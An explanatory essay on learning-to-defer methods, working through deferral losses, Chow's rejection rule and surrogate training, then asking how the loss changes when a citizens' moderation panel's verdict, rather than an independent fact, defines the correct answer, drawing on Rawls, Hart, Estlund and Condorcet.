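# Deferring to a collective procedure when its verdict is the standard of correctness

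## How deferral is scored when true labels exist

Learning to defer is a machine learning technique for dividing decisions between an automated system and an expert, usually a human. Engineers train a model to classify cases, together with a rule that picks which cases to hand over to the expert. The technique was developed with experts such as radiologists in mind, who can be right or wrong about facts that don't depend on their judgment, such as whether a patient has a fracture or a collapsed lung. In some matters, the decision of a vote, jury, citizens' assembly or court instead determines what the right answer is.

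A social media platform might use an AI to apply its rule against harassment. For each reported post, the AI can decide alone whether to keep or remove it, or send it to a standing citizens' panel, a group of users who discuss the matter and vote under fixed rules, and whose decision binds the platform. The platform cannot send every post to people. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for the second quarter of 2023: 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer per month. A panel that has to meet and deliberate would review far fewer posts than a single reviewer.

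A *case*, x, is one matter to decide, here one post. The *true label*, Y, is the correct answer to the case, and its definition does not depend on who decides. *Deferral* means that the AI hands the case over instead of deciding it. A *collective procedure* is a rule-governed way for a group to reach one binding decision, such as the panel, a referendum, a jury or a bench of judges. A *sitting* is one run of the procedure on a case, and the *verdict*, V, is the resulting decision. Because sittings take people's time, each has a *convening cost*, c, expressed as a fraction of the cost of one wrong decision. At c = 0.05, twenty sittings cost as much as one post wrongly removed or wrongly kept.

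We assume for now that whether a post is harassment is a fact and that the panel, like any other expert, can get it wrong. M stands for the expert's answer, whether the expert is the panel or someone else.

### The loss and the best rule

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For one case, the standard loss in learning to defer is

loss = 1[AI decides] × 1[AI's answer ≠ Y] + 1[AI defers] × (1[M ≠ Y] + c)

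where 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Only one half of the sum is ever active. If the AI decides, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If it defers, the loss is c in any event, plus 1 if the expert turns out to be wrong. Deferring therefore lowers the loss only when the AI would have erred and the expert does not. Where both would give the same answer, right or wrong, the platform has paid for a sitting and gained nothing.

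Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote the loss in this zero-one form and let the fee for a query vary from case to case; a single fee is enough here. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, used a slightly more general version that multiplies the expert's error by a weight before adding a fixed fee. A platform that considered a panel's mistakes less damaging than a machine's could set that weight below 1.

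When the AI has to choose, nobody has told it Y, so the best it can do is to make the expected loss small. Let P(Y = k | x) be the probability that k is the correct answer, given everything the AI can observe about the case. If the AI decides, it should give the most probable answer, and its expected loss is

1 − (highest P(Y = k | x)).

If it defers, the expected loss is the expert's chance of error plus the convening cost:

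1 − P(M = Y | x) + c.

Deferral is better when 1 − P(M = Y | x) + c is smaller than 1 − max_k P(Y = k | x). Cancelling the 1s and reversing the signs gives the best rule, which is to defer when P(M = Y | x) − c exceeds the highest P(Y = k | x).

If an expert is right 90% of the time on posts of a certain kind and c = 0.05, the left side is 0.85. If the AI's best answer has an 80% chance of being correct, deciding has an expected loss of 0.20 and deferring has an expected loss of 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, so the AI should defer. At 88%, the expected loss of deciding drops to 0.12, so the AI should decide even though the expert is more accurate, because the expert's advantage of 0.02 is smaller than c.

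The expert can be more likely to be correct than the AI even if the AI is as good as any model could be, because P(Y = k | x) depends only on x, the features that the system has on file. A human may know more, for instance that two quarreling users are old friends who insult each other for fun. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) accounts for this by giving the human decision-maker data that the model lacks.

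### Chow's rule

The idea that a machine should sometimes decline to answer is much older than learning to defer. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a statistical decision problem, with weights on errors, rejections and correct readings, so that a machine could reject a character when guessing would be worse. Chow's rule assumes that an error carries a penalty of 1 and every rejection carries the same penalty r. The best policy is then to abstain when the highest P(Y = k | x) is below 1 − r. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes the binary case with a rejection penalty of 0.2, where the classifier answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so a method only has to learn which side of each threshold a case is on.

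Chow's rule includes no expert. It assigns a fixed penalty to each refused case and ignores what happens to the case afterwards. Madras and colleagues started from this omission, since in practice somebody decides the refused cases, and decides some kinds better than others. Their example is a model that detects melanoma and passes uncertain cases to a doctor. The model is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment. A rule based only on the model's uncertainty would pass those cases on, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

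They also proved how the two approaches connect. If the expert's loss is the same on every case (an infallible expert is the obvious example), there are values of the penalties for which learning to defer and learning to reject have the same objective. In terms of the rule above, an expert who is right 90% of the time on every kind of post gives a fixed bar of 0.85, and that is Chow's rule with r = 0.15. The two part company only when the expert's accuracy varies across cases. Some made-up posts, all with c = 0.05, show both directions:

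| Kind of post | AI's best answer correct | Expert correct | Expected loss if AI decides | Expected loss if AI defers | Best rule | Chow's rule, r = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary insult | 80% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.15 | defer | abstain |
| Plain threat | 88% | 90% | 0.12 | 0.15 | decide | decide |
| Slang that baffles everyone | 60% | 55% | 0.40 | 0.50 | decide | abstain |
| Irony that people catch at once | 93% | 99% | 0.07 | 0.06 | defer | decide |

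The fixed-cost model still requires someone to set the cost of a refusal beforehand. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, describes this as the model's main drawback. An alternative is to fix the *coverage*, the share of cases that the AI must decide itself, and minimise the error on those cases. The same method works for deferral. A platform that can hold two hundred sittings a month can rank posts by how far the expert's chance of being right exceeds the AI's and send the top two hundred, without first setting a cost per sitting.

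### Surrogate losses, and what training needs

The best rule depends on unknown probabilities, so a model has to learn them, or at least learn which is larger, from examples. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the model's internal weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. It cannot minimise the loss above directly, because a small change in the weights usually changes no decisions and so leaves the loss the same. Engineers therefore train on a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that stands in for the real one. They want the surrogate to be *consistent*, meaning that the model that minimises it makes the same decisions as the best rule for the original loss.

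Mozannar and Sontag supplied the first consistent surrogate for learning to defer. Their trick is to treat "defer" as one more label. The model produces a score for each possible answer and one for deferral, and a standard formula (the softmax) converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. For one training case the surrogate is

−log(share of the true label) − 1[M = Y] × log(share of deferral).

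The first part is ordinary classification and raises the share of the correct answer. The second raises the share of deferral, but only on cases where the expert was right. At the minimum, each answer k has the share P(Y = k | x) / (1 + P(M = Y | x)), and deferral has the share P(M = Y | x) / (1 + P(M = Y | x)). The denominators are equal, so picking the largest share means comparing the probability of the AI's best answer with the probability that the expert is right. For the post where these are 80% and 90%, the shares are about 42% for the AI's preferred answer, 11% for the other answer and 47% for deferral, so the system defers.

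This version leaves out the convening cost. Mao and colleagues include it by replacing 1[M = Y] with 1 minus the expert's total cost, which they require to lie between 0 and 1. An error plus a fee of 0.05 costs 1.05, which exceeds that limit. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) therefore scales the expert's cost down, dividing by 1.05 in this case, while an error by the AI still costs 1. This slightly lowers the cost of deferral. In the running example, the AI now has to reach 85.7% instead of 85% before it should decide alone, and the shift grows with the fee.

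The first part of the surrogate takes a case and its true label. The second also takes the expert's answer to the same case and compares it with the label. The training set therefore consists of triples (x, Y, M), and a case missing any of the three does not fit the formula. Simpler methods need the same data. Punzi and colleagues describe a staged design in which engineers train a classifier, then train a second model to predict whether the human errs, and defer wherever the human's predicted error is lower than the classifier's. The second model learns from a record of human errors, and compiling that record also requires comparing M with Y.

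Mozannar and Sontag use a toy problem to show why a joint loss can still help. The data contain two groups, and a human expert classifies the larger one perfectly. The classifier can only separate classes with a straight line. Trained by itself, it fits one line to both groups and fails to separate the classes in either. Trained jointly with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and use its line on the smaller group, where a line is enough. The advantage comes from the classifier's limits and would disappear for a model flexible enough to fit all the data.

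### The method in 2025 and 2026

Madras and colleagues named the problem, and Mozannar and Sontag introduced the loss that people still use. Mozannar and Sontag accepted the earlier framework but objected that its loss is not consistent and that its model does not adapt to the expert. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) starts from their zero-one loss, optimal rule and softmax surrogate, with Y as the true label and M as the answer of a "fallible expert". Dang and colleagues call Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 surrogate the standard for methods that train the classifier and deferral rule together. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) still takes Chow's rule as the definition of optimal rejection and checks a new kind of rejector against it.

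Consistency is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because it concerns the minimum over all possible functions, which no finite model trained on finite data reaches. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) reports that surrogates of this family can underfit (fail to learn even the training data well) despite being consistent. The shares above probably explain part of this. If the expert is always right, even a label that is certain should get a share of only one half, so the classifier has a weaker signal to learn from as the expert improves.

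The learned rules can also defer some kinds of case far more often than others, without anyone intending it. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three common strategies on chest X-rays, with a rare class that made up 3.21% of the training images. When set to defer about a tenth of all cases, the systems deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare class. This is not necessarily a fault, because the best rule would also defer many cases of a kind the model finds hard. But it does mean a panel would see a very different mix of posts from the one users write.

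Much of the newer work changes who the expert is and when the expert is available, with methods for several experts, for experts whose accuracy drifts, and for answers that arrive only on deferred cases. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a large language model's way of answering is fixed, and only the rule for when to pass a question to human experts is learned. The experts have limited capacity, so the cost of deferring depends on the state of the system and is no longer a constant c. Lykouris and Weng model moderation similarly, with posts waiting in a queue for review.

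All of this work keeps the true label Y. Lykouris and Weng assume that a human reviewer observes a post's true harmfulness. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that consistency analyses generally assume the label and the expert's cost are either given or can be obtained without a budget that shapes the learning. Dang and colleagues let cases arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary, but require the label to come from a fixed mechanism. They argue that deferring to experts would otherwise be ill-posed, because an expert's reliability can be judged only against "a consistent source of truth".

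In some standard test sets, the true label is itself decided by a vote. Pesenti and colleagues list two. One is a collection of galaxy images, labeled by the majority view of 30 people on whether the galaxy looks smooth. The other is a collection of about 25,000 tweets, where the majority of three annotators decides whether a tweet is hate speech, merely offensive, or neither. A galaxy has a shape whatever people think, and a vote is a decent way of finding it out. It is less clear that a tweet's category is independent of the vote in the same way. On the platform with the citizens' panel, the users may have agreed that a post counts as harassment if the panel, sitting under its rules, finds that it does. Training needs a case, a true label and an expert's answer. Under that agreement, the post is the case, and if the AI defers, the panel's verdict is the expert's answer, but there is no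 true label separate from the verdict.

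## When a verdict is the standard and when it is only evidence

The platform's users could accept the citizens' panel without letting its verdict define harassment. Some might think that whether a post is harassment is a matter of fact and that the panel is good at recognising it. Others might think that the panel sometimes gets a post wrong but that its decision should stand anyway. The meaning of "the panel erred" depends on which view is right, and the loss can count the panel's errors only if the phrase means something.

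| Relation of the verdict to the correct answer | What makes an answer correct | What "the panel erred" can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | A fact about the post, whoever decides | The verdict missed the fact |
| Binding but fallible | A rule that the panel has a duty to apply | The panel misapplied the rule, and its decision stands |
| Constitutive | The verdict | Only that the panel broke its own procedural rules |
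| Hypothetical | The verdict that the panel would reach under better conditions | The actual verdict differs from that one |

### Verdicts as evidence

Much of the vocabulary here comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999), which distinguishes three kinds of procedural justice. Rawls illustrates *perfect* procedural justice with the division of a cake. If a fair division is an equal one, one person can cut the cake and take the last slice, which gives the cutter a reason to cut evenly. Everyone knows beforehand what a fair result is, and the procedure is sure to produce it. A criminal trial is an example of *imperfect* procedural justice. The court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but no rules of evidence lead to that result every time, and an innocent person can be convicted even when everyone follows the law carefully. In *pure* procedural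 justice, there is no independent criterion for the right result, and whatever a fair procedure produces is fair.

*Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, classes the cake and the trial as "impure" cases because the justice of the procedure depends on the justice of its outcomes. In a pure case, the justice of the outcome depends on the justice of the procedure. The entry's example is a lottery, where no particular winner is the just one until a fair draw picks somebody.

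A trial is the model case of a verdict that serves as evidence. The verdict is a sign, possibly a very good one, of a fact that does not depend on it. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet showed why a vote can be better evidence than one person's opinion. If each voter has the same chance, above one half, of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the voters err independently, the majority is right more often than any single voter. Its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter has a 60% chance, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11, and 98% in a group of 101. If each voter's chance is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single voter. With a 40% chance each, the majority in a group of 11 is right only about 25% of the time.

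Rawls warned against applying this result to legislators who have talked to each other, since discussion makes their votes dependent, and the same holds for the panel. In the extreme case, ten members adopt the opinion of the most persuasive one, and the majority is no more likely to be right than that member alone, at 60%. Rawls still expected discussion to improve decisions on the whole, because no member knows everything the others know.

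The loss from the previous section applies unchanged when the panel's verdict is only evidence of the correct answer. Training labels still have to come from somewhere other than the panel, and they may be hard to get, but the panel's error has its ordinary meaning.

### Final and fallible

People can also have a duty to follow a verdict that they know to be wrong. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained how in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a game. At first the players keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule. Later they appoint an official scorer, whose rulings are final. The scoring rule stays the same, and the scorer has a duty to apply it as well as possible. A player who calls out the score is applying the rule, not predicting the scorer's ruling, and may turn out to disagree with the scorer. Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion",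 in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses.

Hart rejected his opponents' view that the law is whatever the courts say it is. His account requires that people other than officials can apply rules, and the chapter containing the scorer example, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, opens with the claim that law depends on a widespread ability to recognise particular acts as instances of general classes. Hart thought that judges sometimes make law when the rules don't settle a case, but as Shiner (2011) notes in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, he claimed only that this discretion doesn't turn a court into the scorer in a game of scorer's discretion. An occasional bad ruling doesn't change which game people are playing, but if the scorer regularly ignored the rule and the players went along with it, they would be playing scorer's discretion.

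Real rulebooks combine the two elements in the way Hart described. Softball Canada's *Rule 12* gives the official scorer "sole authority" over decisions involving judgement, such as whether a batter reached first base on a hit or a fielding error, but forbids decisions that conflict with the playing rules. The newsletter Sports Litigation Alert describes a 1981 case in which high school football officials failed to award a first down that a team had earned. The Supreme Court of Georgia declined to provide a remedy, so the mistaken ruling stood.

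In *Brown v. Allen* (1953), a case about federal review of state convictions, US Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson wrote of his own court that "we are infallible only because we are final". He supposed that a still higher court would overturn a good share of the Supreme Court's reversals, and added that a reversal does not prove that justice has been better done. His remark explains why nobody can officially correct the court's errors, but leaves open whether there is a right answer for the court to miss. People sometimes quote him as if he had made the stronger claim that the last court makes its answers right.

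The philosopher Ronald Dworkin separated three senses of "discretion", which Shiner goes through. A person may have discretion because the decision requires judgement, because no other official can review it, or because no standard binds the person making it. Jackson was writing about immunity from review, while scorer's discretion is a game in which no standard binds the scorer. Dworkin illustrates the difference a standard makes with a lieutenant's order. If a lieutenant tells a sergeant to take the five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant can pick the wrong men, even if nobody ever checks. If the order is to take any five, no choice is wrong in that way.

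David Estlund applied a similar idea to democracy in *Democratic Authority* (2008) under the name *epistemic proceduralism*. On Estlund's account, a law has authority because the procedure that produced it tends to reach correct decisions, even if that particular law is mistaken. The procedure must do better than chance, and better than other arrangements that people with differing but reasonable outlooks could all accept. A voter on the losing side can believe that the majority was mistaken and still have a duty to comply, much as a prison officer has a duty to hold someone wrongly convicted in a properly conducted trial.

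Kristan argues in *A Paradox of Hart's Fallible Finality* that this position is contradictory. If a final ruling can be legally wrong, then it is sometimes legally correct to do what is not legally correct. The obvious reply is to distinguish what the rule required before the ruling from what people must do after it. Kristan tests three solutions and finds that none justifies separating finality from infallibility. Engineers don't need to settle this dispute if they record both what the rule required (Y) and what the panel decided (V) in each case. They still have to choose which record to train a model on. A model trained on Y will make some decisions that the panel would overturn, and a model trained on V will also learn the panel's mistakes.

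### Verdicts that settle the matter

Rawls's example of pure procedural justice in *A Theory of Justice* is a series of fair bets. The bets have an expected gain of zero, everyone enters them voluntarily and nobody cheats. However the money ends up, the distribution is fair, or at least not unfair.

From this example Rawls drew the requirement that the procedure "must actually be carried out". Suppose four people each have $100. Fair bets among them could produce any division of the $400, including one in which a single player has everything. That division is fair if the player won the money in fair bets. A player who grabbed the stakes couldn't justify it by pointing out that fair bets could have led to the same division, because that is true of every division. Since no independent criterion exists, nobody can tell whether the division is fair without knowing how it came about.

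In later work, which Oba quotes in *Procedure-Based Substantive Equality*, Rawls repeated that a fair distribution arises only through the "actual working" of a fair social process. Oba also stresses that, for Rawls, following the rules of each transaction is not enough. The background has to be fair too, and institutions have to restore it when many fair transactions gradually distort it. Rawls's illustration is the draft in professional sports, which gives the weakest teams first choice of new players. By analogy, a panel on which only one faction of users could win a seat would not settle what harassment is, even if it followed its voting rules perfectly.

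When the panel's verdict is the standard of correctness, an outvoted member can regret the verdict or campaign for a different rule, but cannot claim that the panel overlooked what the post really was.

### What the procedure would decide under better conditions

Suppose that three of the panel's eleven members were ill, the discussion lasted ten minutes, and nobody told the panel that the two quarrelling users were old friends. Under the hypothetical relation, the correct answer is what the full panel would have decided if it had had enough time and known about the friendship. The procedure still determines what is correct, but an actual verdict can be wrong because the circumstances of a particular sitting no longer count.

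Rawls used a standard like this for legislation, on which a law is sufficiently just if most participants in an ideal procedure would favour it. His ideal legislators know general facts about their society but nothing about their own position in it, and they vote on what justice requires, ignoring their interests.

Anyone using such a standard has to specify the better conditions. An hour of discussion might lead to one verdict and a week with expert witnesses to another, and nobody observes either. Rawls admitted that his test is often indeterminate and concluded that justice is then equally indeterminate. He also said that even the ideal legislature is an imperfect procedure, whose vote is an estimate of what best fits the principles of justice. On that description, the idealised verdict is excellent evidence, but the principles remain the standard. Someone who holds the hypothetical view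 strictly has to go further than Rawls and deny that the idealised verdict is an estimate of anything.

### An AI that forecasts the verdict perfectly

If the verdict is only evidence, an AI that can predict exactly what the panel would decide from the features of any post should never defer. It can always give the panel's answer itself, so its best answer is at least as likely to be correct as the panel's. In symbols, the highest P(Y = k | x) is at least P(M = Y | x), so the condition for deferral cannot hold for any positive convening cost. If the panel is right 90% of the time, the AI is right at least 90% of the time and saves the 0.05 per sitting. It may do better by giving a different answer on posts where it has reason to think the panel is wrong.

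The binding relation is harder to apply before the panel has ruled. Suppose the AI foresees that the panel will wrongly remove a post. Keeping the post is correct under the rule, but if users can appeal, the panel would overturn that decision. Removing it would avoid the appeal, but the AI would knowingly make a mistake. The reasons for accepting a wrong verdict don't clearly justify that. Estlund's account gives authority to decisions the procedure has already produced, and the panel hasn't yet made one.

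Rawls's argument leaves a gap concerning the constitutive relation. It shows that "could have resulted from a fair procedure" is far too permissive a test, because almost any distribution passes. A perfect forecast supports a much stricter claim, that one particular verdict *would* have resulted, and the objection about permissiveness does not apply to it. Rawls's conclusion, as worded, excludes this claim too, since he held that a procedure makes its outcome fair only if people actually carry it out, but he gave no separate argument against it.

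Ordinary examples support the "actually carried out" requirement in some cases. A couple who would certainly have married on Saturday are not married if the wedding does not take place. A candidate whom flawless polls show to be the winner has no right to take office without an election. Marriage and public office are statuses that, under the rules, people acquire only through an event. If "harassment" on the platform is a status of that kind, a post that the panel never considered doesn't have it, and the AI's decision to remove the post is neither correct nor incorrect. If users care only about which posts stay up, the perfect forecast gives them the same result as the panel would have. Any remaining complaint is that the AI decided something that was the panel's to decide, which is a different kind of problem from error. The requirement is therefore a good reason to deny that a forecast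 *is* a verdict, and a weaker reason to think that acting on the forecast does harm.

A fair lottery doesn't raise the difficulty, since nobody can forecast it. With 1,000 tickets, even the best guess is right only one time in 1,000. An AI that did much better would have found a defect in the draw or learned the result after the draw took place.

If the standard is the verdict a hypothetical well-informed panel would reach, the AI has been forecasting the wrong thing by predicting the actual panel's verdict, which may differ. If it could perfectly forecast the well-informed panel's verdict, it would be correct by definition, and an actual sitting would be useful only as evidence.

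### Whether any real procedure is purely constitutive

Majorities can decide wrongly, so it seems that a vote alone can't make a verdict correct. Suppose the panel keeps a post by one user and later removes an identical post by a member of an unpopular group. Few people would say that the vote made the second post harassment. Rawls rejected the view that whatever the majority wills is right. He held that any feasible political procedure may produce an unjust outcome, and that citizens can accept a vote as binding without submitting their judgement to it.

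Estlund also argued that if only the fairness of the procedure mattered, a coin flip would do as well as a vote, since it favours nobody. Most people would object to settling a law by coin flip. They seem to want a procedure that responds to reasons, which suggests that they think some outcomes are better than others regardless of the vote.

The legal scholar Tallarita (2026) makes a related point about baseball in *Calling Balls and Strikes*, which retells an old story about three umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and a third insists that they are nothing until he calls them. The official rules seem to give the third umpire some support, because they define a strike as a pitch "when so called by the umpire", but they go on to list the circumstances, such as some part of the ball passing through the strike zone. Tallarita argues that balls and strikes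 don't always exist independently of the umpire's interpretation, but that calls can still be right or wrong by the rules, shared practices and unwritten principles of the game. An umpire who calls a strike is claiming that others ought to see it as a strike too. Panel members who argue about whether a post is harassment are making the same sort of claim, and it is hard to see what they would be arguing about if the vote alone made a post harassment.

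Kazeev and Phan (2026) make a similar argument about choosing values for AI systems in *Position*. They object to proposals to have stakeholders negotiate the standards an AI should follow, because if the stakeholders have bad values, the negotiation may endorse those values. They would train AI to be competent within fixed constraints of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that hold whatever people prefer. Within those constraints, they accept a wide range of legitimate tradeoffs between values.

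Rawls's notion of *quasi-pure* procedural justice is a very similar reply to the objection. The principles of justice rule out some laws and leave a range of others open. For example, a society's rate of saving for later generations must avoid certain extremes, but the principles do not fix an exact rate. A law within the range is just if the legislature has enacted it in an authorised way. Enactment does not make a law outside the range just. Even within the range, Rawls called the majority's decision "practically authoritative, though not definitive". The vote does not literally define the right result, but the dissenters cannot establish their case from principles that everyone shares.

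This reply gives up the claim that a whole procedure is constitutive. I think it is right to do so, because the relation between verdict and correctness can change from case to case within one procedure. On the platform, a plain death threat has one acceptable answer, which is removal. A post identical to one the panel has kept also has one acceptable answer, unless the panel has a reason to treat the two differently. An ironic insult between rival football fans may have two acceptable answers. The threat has a true label, and a panel that left it up would be wrong in the ordinary sense. The insult has no true label that a learner could obtain, either because none exists or because nobody can establish it.

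The reply is weakest at the boundary of the range. If a court or an appeals panel draws it, we again have to explain how that body's verdict relates to the correct answer. Kazeev and Phan face the same problem, and they list among the objections they have to answer the charge that their floor is itself culturally laden.

Another reply is that critics are using a different standard. A user can call a verdict unjust without denying that, under the agreed rules, it settles which posts the platform removes, just as someone can think a lottery winner didn't deserve the money. This reply works well for lotteries but less well for the panel, whose members are supposed to consider whether the post really is harassment.

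### Whether the procedure followed its rules

Whether a verdict is the standard or only evidence, people can check that a session followed its own rules. They can check whether enough members attended, whether both users had a chance to respond, whether a member with a personal stake took part, and whether the clerk counted the votes correctly. None of these questions depends on whether the post was harassment, and an outsider can answer most of them from the minutes.

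When a verdict is the standard of correctness, a breach of procedure leaves the question unsettled, since Rawls's account covers only procedures that people have properly followed. When a verdict is only evidence, it may be true despite the breach. A jury that heard an illegally obtained confession may well have convicted the right person. When a verdict is binding but fallible, a serious breach is typically what allows someone to challenge its finality.

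Courts often limit themselves to something close to this check when they review private bodies. ABA Journal's *High school fumbles a last-gasp legal play over playoff game* describes a 2014 suit by a school in New York State against its athletic association, over a player who had appeared in only two regular-season games because of an injury. The judge rejected the suit, quoting a precedent that courts should not interfere unless there is evidence of arbitrary or capricious acts or an abuse of discretion. Under that test, a court checks somewhat more than whether the association followed its rules, because it can also reject decisions that no sensible reading of the rules could support. But it does not decide whether the association was right.

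Engineers can use the check to clean the learner's data by discarding verdicts from improper sittings before training on the rest. The check cannot replace the label, because a panel may follow every rule and still reach a prejudiced decision. It also doesn't apply to posts that the AI decides alone, because they have no sitting to check.

### A lottery, a jury and a city budget

Suppose a city allocates 100 flats among 1,000 applicants by lottery, and no applicant has a claim to a flat before the draw. This is about as close as real procedures come to being purely constitutive, because the draw itself determines who should get a flat. The result is wrong only if the draw is run improperly, for example if an official leaves out some tickets. People can still protest that the flats should have gone to the applicants in greatest need. That is most naturally an objection to holding a lottery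 at all. But if the city's rules had already promised priority to homeless families, a draw that ignored that promise would give a wrong result, and only the choice among equally needy applicants would be left to chance.

Rawls treats a criminal jury's verdict as evidence of the correct answer, which fits the question of whether the defendant fired the gun. But the verdict is binding as well as fallible, since an acquittal is normally final even if the defendant did fire it. Juries also decide whether a defendant used reasonable force in self-defence. Some would say the jury discovers the limits of reasonable force, others that it sets them within a certain range. And whatever the facts, only a verdict or a guilty plea makes someone a convict, so even a perfect forecast of a conviction would not allow the state to imprison anyone.

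The vote on a city's budget is the most disputed of the three. Rawls's quasi-pure account suits it, because a budget that closed the polling stations in one district would violate equal political liberty whatever the majority wanted, while a choice between libraries and parks may lie within the permitted range. Rawls also noted that judgements on economic policy often rest on speculative theories, so that the most one can say of a policy is that it is not clearly unjust. But someone who follows Condorcet could say that one budget would serve the city best and that councillors are estimating which. Estlund could agree that the council may be wrong and explain why its vote binds residents anyway. Someone who thinks a budget should only reflect a fair count of what residents want would say that the vote settles the matter. A learner would have trouble finding a label under any of these views,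 but they differ in how a better economic forecast by an AI would be useful. The forecast could show that the council chose the wrong budget if there is a best one, but if the vote settles the matter, the forecast is useful only to councillors who have not voted yet.

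## The loss with the verdict in place of the label

Some posts, such as the ironic insult between rival football fans, have no obtainable true label, so an AI's answer can only be checked against the panel's verdict. The obvious way to keep using the loss is to replace the true label Y with the verdict V. The expert's answer M is also the panel's verdict, so V replaces M too.

| Part of the loss | With a true label | With the verdict as the standard |
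|---|---|---|
| AI decides | 1[AI's answer ≠ Y] | 1[AI's answer ≠ V] |
| AI defers: the expert's error | 1[M ≠ Y] | 1[V ≠ V], which is always 0 |
| AI defers: the convening cost | c | c |

The loss for one case becomes

loss = 1[AI decides] × 1[AI's answer ≠ V] + 1[AI defers] × c.

If the AI decides a post, the panel never reviews it, so V has to mean the verdict the panel would have reached. Writing the loss this way assumes that a forecast of that verdict can be right or wrong. The error term doesn't cover the complaint that the decision was the panel's to make, so the loss needs a separate authority cost. Replacing the label with the verdict suits only posts with more than one acceptable answer. The standard loss still applies to posts with only one, such as a plain death threat.

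### The rule that follows

If the AI gives answer k, its expected loss is the chance that the panel would have decided differently, 1 − P(V = k | x). This is the *reversal probability*, and the AI makes it as small as possible by giving the most probable verdict. Deferring costs c whatever the panel decides. The AI should therefore defer when

1 − max_k P(V = k | x) > c.

This is Chow's rule with the rejection penalty r equal to c, applied to a forecast of the verdict. Mozannar and Sontag point out that their loss reduces to learning with rejection if every deferral carries the same constant penalty, as it does after this substitution. The panel is now the infallible expert that Madras and colleagues describe. It is infallible by definition, so no record of its verdicts could count against it, whereas a radiologist would need a long record of correct diagnoses to be called infallible.

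Suppose that c = 0.10. If the AI forecasts a 97% chance that the panel would remove a post, deciding alone has an expected loss of 0.03, so the AI removes the post. If it forecasts a 70% chance, deciding alone has an expected loss of 0.30, so the AI sends the post to the panel, for a loss of 0.10. The AI decides alone when it is more than 90% confident of the panel's verdict. For a batch of 1,000 posts, 900 with a 97% forecast and 100 with a 70% forecast, the expected loss is 27 + 30 = 57 if the AI decides them all, 100 if it sends them all to the panel, and 27 + 10 = 37 if it follows the rule.

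These calculations assume that the forecasts match how often the panel would actually agree. If the AI forecasts 97% agreement on posts where the panel would agree only 85% of the time, it decides them at an average loss of 0.15 each, when a sitting would have meant a loss of 0.10. If the panel would agree 92% of the time, the error is harmless because both 97% and 92% are above the 90% threshold for deciding without a sitting.

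### Training on verdicts

For any set of costs, Mozannar and Sontag's general surrogate weights each option by how much cheaper it is than the most expensive one. Here a wrong answer costs 1, the right answer costs 0 and deferral costs c, so the surrogate for one case is

−log(share of V) − (1 − c) × log(share of deferral).

With the verdict in place of the label, the weight on deferral is the same for every post and no longer depends on whether the expert was right. When the loss is minimized, answer k has the share P(V = k | x) / (2 − c), and deferral has the share (1 − c) / (2 − c), which is 47.4% when c = 0.10. The AI's preferred answer gets 51.1% on the 97/3 post, so the AI decides, and 36.8% on the 70/30 post, so it defers.

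A deferral share that never changes contains no information about the panel. Engineers could drop it, train an ordinary classifier to forecast verdicts, and compare its highest probability with 1 − c. They would need only pairs (x, V) instead of the triples (x, Y, M) the standard method needs. Joint training would still help a model too simple to forecast verdicts on every kind of post, as in Mozannar and Sontag's toy problem.

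Mozannar and Sontag's tuning weight also changes its meaning. It multiplies the classification part of the surrogate on cases where the expert was right, and setting it below 1 normally makes the model concentrate on cases where the expert fails. When the verdict is the label, the expert never fails, so the weight applies to every post, and the AI defers whenever its highest forecast is below 1 divided by the weight. Any weight below 1 makes the AI defer on everything, and a weight of 1.11 reproduces the 90% line. The weight therefore becomes another way to set the convening cost.

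### Severity weights

Every reversal has cost 1 so far, but some matter more than others. Mozannar and Sontag's general loss allows the cost of the AI's answer to depend on the case. Let s be the *severity* of a reversal, measured in ordinary wrong decisions. The AI should then defer when

s × (1 − max_k P(V = k | x)) > c.

At s = 5, the expected loss on the 97/3 post is 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 if the AI decides it and 0.10 if the panel sits, so this post goes to the panel too.

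| Severity s | Forecast at which the AI decides alone (c = 0.10) | The 97/3 post | The 70/30 post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | any | decide (0.006) | decide (0.06) |
| 1 | 90% or more | decide (0.03) | defer (0.30) |
| 5 | 98% or more | defer (0.15) | defer (1.50) |
| 20 | 99.5% or more | defer (0.60) | defer (6.00) |

The numbers in brackets are the expected losses if the AI decides.

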